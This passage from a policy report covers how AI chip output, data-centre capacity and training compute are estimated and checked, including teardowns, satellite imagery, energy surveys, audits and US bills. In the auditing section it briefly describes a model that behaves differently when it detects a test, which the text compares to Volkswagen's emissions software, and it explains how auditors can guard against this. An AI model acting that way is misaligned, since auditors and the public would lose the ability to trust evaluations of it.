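Officials sometimes leave out ranges for fear of losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, presented either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the number was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from the verbal statements, so a vague warning can reduce trust more than a range does while giving less information.

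*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr et al., 2022) extended this to whole messages. British participants read either a persuasive text or a balanced one that disclosed risks and uncertainties. They trusted the two about equally on Covid-19 vaccines and trusted the balanced one more on nuclear power. But those who read the persuasive text were more likely to vote for new nuclear plants. An official who wants a particular decision may therefore have a reason to leave out the uncertainty, even if disclosing it would not reduce trust.

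Stating uncertainty can also improve decisions. In an earlier experiment, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to decide when to pay for salting roads to prevent ice. Those who received the probability of freezing along with the forecast temperature made better choices than those who received the temperature alone. They also lost less trust in the forecasts after errors.

These results may not transfer fully to AI estimates. The participants were mostly members of the public, and ministers may react differently. The ranges were also far narrower than those in many AI estimates. A minister who hears that smugglers brought in between 17,000 and 772,000 chips might reasonably conclude that nobody knows how many there were.

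### Wording that survives quotation

Caveats that sit beside a number rarely last, as the American 75% share of AI compute and the 140,000 smuggled chips both showed.

Journalists kept the range in David Sacks's "3-6 months", probably because he gave no single figure they could use instead. Giving only a range can preserve an estimate's uncertainty when others repeat it, but any error in the range can be repeated too.

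The Commission used a similar method in the table comparing policy options in its impact assessment. It replaced exact totals with plus and minus signs, each standing for a range such as €5 billion to €20 billion, and explained that the estimates were too uncertain for greater precision.

The executive summary could have treated capacity the same way by saying, "By 2036, the EU could be short of 12 to 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity if supply and demand grow at similar rates." A journalist would have to rewrite that sentence to get a single number from it. Planners who need a central figure for their models could still find the 19 gigawatts in the annex.

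People tend to discard very wide ranges, so an official can instead state a conclusion that holds across the whole range. For smuggling in 2024, the official might write, "Smugglers probably brought in at least 17,000 AI chips, and possibly many times more." This is enough to support a larger enforcement budget, without giving readers a figure to use in estimating China's total computing power.

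## Independent checks and better primary data

Making an estimate more accurate requires new evidence from people who have examined the hardware, tested the model or seen the company's records, because adding a warning leaves the estimate itself unchanged.

### Taking chips apart

Engineers can often tell who made a chip by opening it and comparing the silicon with known designs. TechInsights used this method to find TSMC dies and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory in several of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports. TSMC did not dispute the finding. The company said in a statement quoted in *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件* that the dies appeared to be of a kind TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making them.

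A teardown is very reliable about the chip on the bench but much less so about the rest. Suppose every chip in a random sample of n contains TSMC dies. At 95% confidence, the share of all 910Cs with TSMC dies is then at least:

minimum share = 0.05^(1/n)

If a laboratory opens five randomly chosen Huawei 910Cs and finds only foreign-made dies, it can say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of all 910Cs have foreign dies. Huawei could still be making almost half of them with Chinese dies. With 20 chips, the lower bound rises to 86%. Real samples are also not random, because the laboratory takes whatever chips it can get, and those may be old stock.

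Teardowns also can't show how many chips exist, so doing more of them would not settle the disagreement between CSIS and SemiAnalysis over how many TSMC dies Huawei had. The full results usually cost money too. TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* directs readers to its sales team and subscriber platform, so a government can buy the evidence but most critics of its policy can't check it.

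### Satellite images and permits

AI data centres produce so much heat that most have large cooling units outside, where satellites can photograph them. For its database of data centres, Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, then estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

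IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Few checks agree that closely. The product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of 2, but Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same figures it uses to measure the error, so the true error may be somewhat larger.

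Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

Permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators. But permits describe plans, which can change. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

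Satellite images are most useful where companies publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* notes coloured streaks over some cooling fans in an August 2026 image, which show that the fans were turning and the building was probably in use. But the computing estimate assumes that Huawei filled the site with its own chips. The same power could run roughly 117,000 H100s, at about 1,450 watts each.

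Satellite images also miss a lot. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling fans, small sites attract little attention, and images don't show which company is renting the chips. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times the capacity in the database.

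Low-resolution satellite images are free, but counting a data center's cooling fans requires commercial images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Outsiders can therefore repeat Epoch AI's calculations more easily than its fan counts. The paper also notes that SemiAnalysis sells access to its own satellite-based model.

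### Compulsory energy reports

Data-centre operators meter their electricity use, so a good survey of them should be far more accurate than a satellite estimate, but getting them to answer is difficult.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires a yearly report from any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association. About 770 facilities took part in the reporting behind the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* puts that at about 36% of those eligible. This share is uncertain because researchers had to estimate how many facilities were eligible. No country could supply full information,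 according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*.

With so few replies, the total depends on how much electricity the missing data centres use. If they use as much on average as those that reported, the true total is 2.8 times the reported one. If they use half as much, it is 1.9 times, and if they use twice as much, it is 4.6 times. In *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*, the Green Web Foundation said it knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report, which probably explains much of the missing data.

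Texas got a much better response. The governor ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to send data-centre developers more than 250 questions, and 95% of projects replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Developers may have been more willing to answer ERCOT because they depend on its grid. ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, but only six projects had agreed by 3 December.

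The US government does not yet have a national count. A Harvard-led study estimated from building footprints that 403 very large American data centres use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. In Virginia, the facilities in the study accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while the utility Dominion said data centres made up 28% of its own Virginia sales. The two percentages cover different areas and kinds of data centre, so the gap doesn't measure the study's error, but it suggests how much a study of only the largest sites can leave out.

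The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It had identified 196 companies to ask in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed a yearly national survey of data centres with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity. In April, the agency's head had promised a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), but EIA did not specify in the November notice whether companies must answer, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes. Such a survey carries legal risk, since EIA stopped a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

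Officials could also ask the utilities, which charge data centres for electricity. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would make EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly survey of electricity suppliers. If a data centre and its utility reported separately, officials could compare the two figures.

Even perfect electricity data would leave the amount of computing uncertain. Nvidia's GB200 provides about 1.7 times as much computing power per watt as the H100, so officials also need to know which chips a site contains.

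### Technical documentation and government testing

The EU can get training compute figures more directly, from developers themselves. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, time and energy used in training, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Officials can check whether the reported compute fits the training time and energy, but a developer could report three figures that are consistent and still wrong. Bills from a cloud provider would be a better check because they come from another company.

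The act's scientific panel can alert the Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic-risk classification. The panel has to explain its reasons, and it can ask the Commission to request information from the developer. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, hire independent experts and demand access to the source code.

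CAISI and UK AISI began in a much weaker legal position because neither could require a developer to hand over a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release, but such agreements are voluntary, and a company can decline to renew one. Neither body needs permission to test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4.

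Funding also differed widely at the start. Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI £100 million in 2023, while Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. By 2025, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Testers need that expertise because a score can depend heavily on the set-up, as CAISI's and METR's results show. Tests measure what a model can do, not how much compute went into it, so they can't replace the AI Act's documentation.

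### Outside audits

An auditor can check a company's claims against records the public never sees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for the leading AI developers. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and to examine the whole company, including the internal models that outsiders know least about.

The paper describes four "AI Assurance Levels". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1, the paper's recommended baseline, roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. Level 4 would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. A government that required only Level 1 would therefore learn little more than it does now.

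Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could similarly show auditors a safer model than the one its customers use, or a model could behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing for themselves what to inspect and comparing it with what the company runs.

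The agencies that use these estimates also need independent checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to see most agency records. Its 1998 review of the supercomputer limits exposed weak evidence, but it came more than two years after the limits had changed, and GAO did not receive all the analysis it had asked for. GAO reviews are therefore better at discouraging weak evidence in later decisions than at correcting the decision under review.

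### When agreement means little

Estimates that agree may simply share a source. A month after McGuire published his claim about the effect of selling China 3 million H200s, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, repeated it in almost the same words. It also wrote that America's best AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. By June, Feith (2026) had given the Senate Banking Committee the same seventeenfold figure. A senator who read all three documents might understandably have felt more confident than after reading one, even though FDD Action added no new evidence for the H200 claim and Feith's figure may have come from the same source as FDD Action's.

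How much several estimates add depends on the correlation between their errors. For n equally good estimates with a correlation of ρ between each pair:

effective number of independent estimates = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.8, they are worth 1.2.

Officials rarely know how correlated the estimates are, but they can often trace the inputs. For each estimate, they can write down the calculation, list its inputs and find out who first observed or guessed each one. Inputs with the same origin count once. The most important count is the number of separate origins for the input with the largest error. If that input is the factory's yield, for example, and every estimate uses the same guess at it, ten independent sources for the chip's speed don't help.

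Here is a rough version of this test for Huawei's output in 2025:

| Estimate | Main basis | New origin? |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 805,000 | Its own model of dies and memory | Yes |
| Epoch AI, 800,000 | Largely SemiAnalysis | Mostly no |
| Nvidia, 1 million | SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein and others | No |
| IDC, 812,000 | Its own count of shipments | Probably |
| *Wall Street Journal*, more than 800,000 | News reporting | Possibly |

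The five figures come from at most two or three original sources. IDC's count would be more useful if outsiders could see how IDC produced it.

By the same test, Epoch AI's data-centre database can't confirm its estimate of world chip sales. Epoch AI gets the 46% coverage figure by comparing the computing power it has found with the total in its chip sales data, so anyone who used that percentage to scale up the database would get the sales total back. Epoch AI also uses its data on chip owners to infer which chips are in many of the buildings. The cooling equipment in a satellite image is independent evidence of a site's power, but the estimated number of chips inside often depends on the sales data.

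Officials can also learn from estimates that disagree. Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. By the institute's own figure for American production, that is roughly 170,000 to 340,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects 880,000. At least one of these estimates must be far off, and comparing their inputs would show an official which assumption to investigate.

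### Confidentiality, cost and capture

Companies object that detailed reports could reveal their business plans or expose their sites to attack. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, asked the EU to balance transparency with business confidentiality in its data-centre scheme. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT thought developers were reluctant partly because it had asked to publish their exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county.

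Governments can meet much of this objection by collecting detailed answers and publishing only totals, as EIA plans to do. But the law that protects the answers EIA collects also restricts them to statistical uses, so an export-control official could not search them for smuggled chips. Totals are also harder for outsiders to check. Letting a few independent researchers examine the individual answers under secrecy rules and publish an error range for the total would be a sensible compromise.

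EIA expects 1,400 data centres to spend 12,200 hours a year on its survey, at a total cost of about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 each. That total would build about 30 kilowatts of data-centre capacity, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Full audits would cost much more. AVERI, whose main purpose is to develop and promote auditing, was seeking $13 million for a staff of 14. It makes sense to reserve full audits for the few developers whose mistakes could do the most harm.

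Capture is the hardest of the three problems to solve. An auditor that depends on a company for access or money may avoid criticising it. AVERI accepts free use of AI models but no money from their developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AVERI has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage describes these donors as insiders who want more accountability, but they may also hold shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited.

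Legal rights of access would help because companies could no longer punish a critical auditor by shutting it out. The EU's code of practice moves toward this by asking developers of systemic-risk models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Governments could also choose the auditor, or require it to be independent of both sides, as the H200 rule does for its testing laboratories.

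### Bills for official assessments

Several proposals in Congress would make the US government produce its own figures on China.

| Proposal | Who reports | How often | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Power Report Act | Commerce and State Departments | Yearly for three years after the first report | Chip output, total compute, smuggling and models |
| SCALE Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Department and Director of National Intelligence | At least yearly | AI hardware in China and other rival countries |
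| H.R. 5287 | Defense Department | Yearly for five years after the first report | Chip manufacturing |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Director of National Intelligence | Once | Chip production |
| House spending bill (draft) | State Department | Once | AI development and progress on benchmarks |

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the five. It would require officials to report China's AI chip output for the past year and a forecast for the next in the unclassified part, subject to protection of sources. Such a report would have exposed the gap between the Commerce Department's figure for Huawei and the one reported from the White House. FDD Action supported the House version, arguing that policymakers were making major decisions without adequate information.

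But the Senate bill does not require error ranges. It also lets officials consult research organisations and "relevant media outlets", so an outside estimate could become the official figure. Congress could fix both problems by requiring an error range and a list of the inputs that officials had checked themselves.

None of the sponsors can count on a quick vote. James Moylan, who sponsored the House version, submitted it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July while the Senate's was stalled, according to MeriTalk. The AI OVERWATCH Act was due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

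John Moolenaar's draft SCALE Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), would go further by tying export limits to the estimates. American companies could sell China chips up to 10% more powerful than the best Chinese chip in mass production. A Chinese chip would count as mass-produced only if it alone could meet at least 25% of demand from China and the other countries the bill covers. If no chip met that threshold, officials would refuse all licences.

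A modest error could change the result of that test. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. That would be 25% of demand if demand were 3 million chips, but only 19% if it were 4 million, the number IDC says shipped in China in 2025. True demand may be higher, because buyers can't get all the chips they want. The draft also excludes chips made abroad from its definition of Chinese production, so a teardown that found TSMC dies could affect whether a chip model qualified.

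The draft's other limit would be much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Officials would presume denial of any licence that took the AI hardware available to China and the other covered countries above 5% of the American total. In the cluster data from March 2025, China alone had about 20% as much as the United States, and it still had about 10% under the correction that lowers its share most. A rough estimate is enough to apply the 5% limit, but the 25% test would need better data on Huawei's output and Chinese demand.
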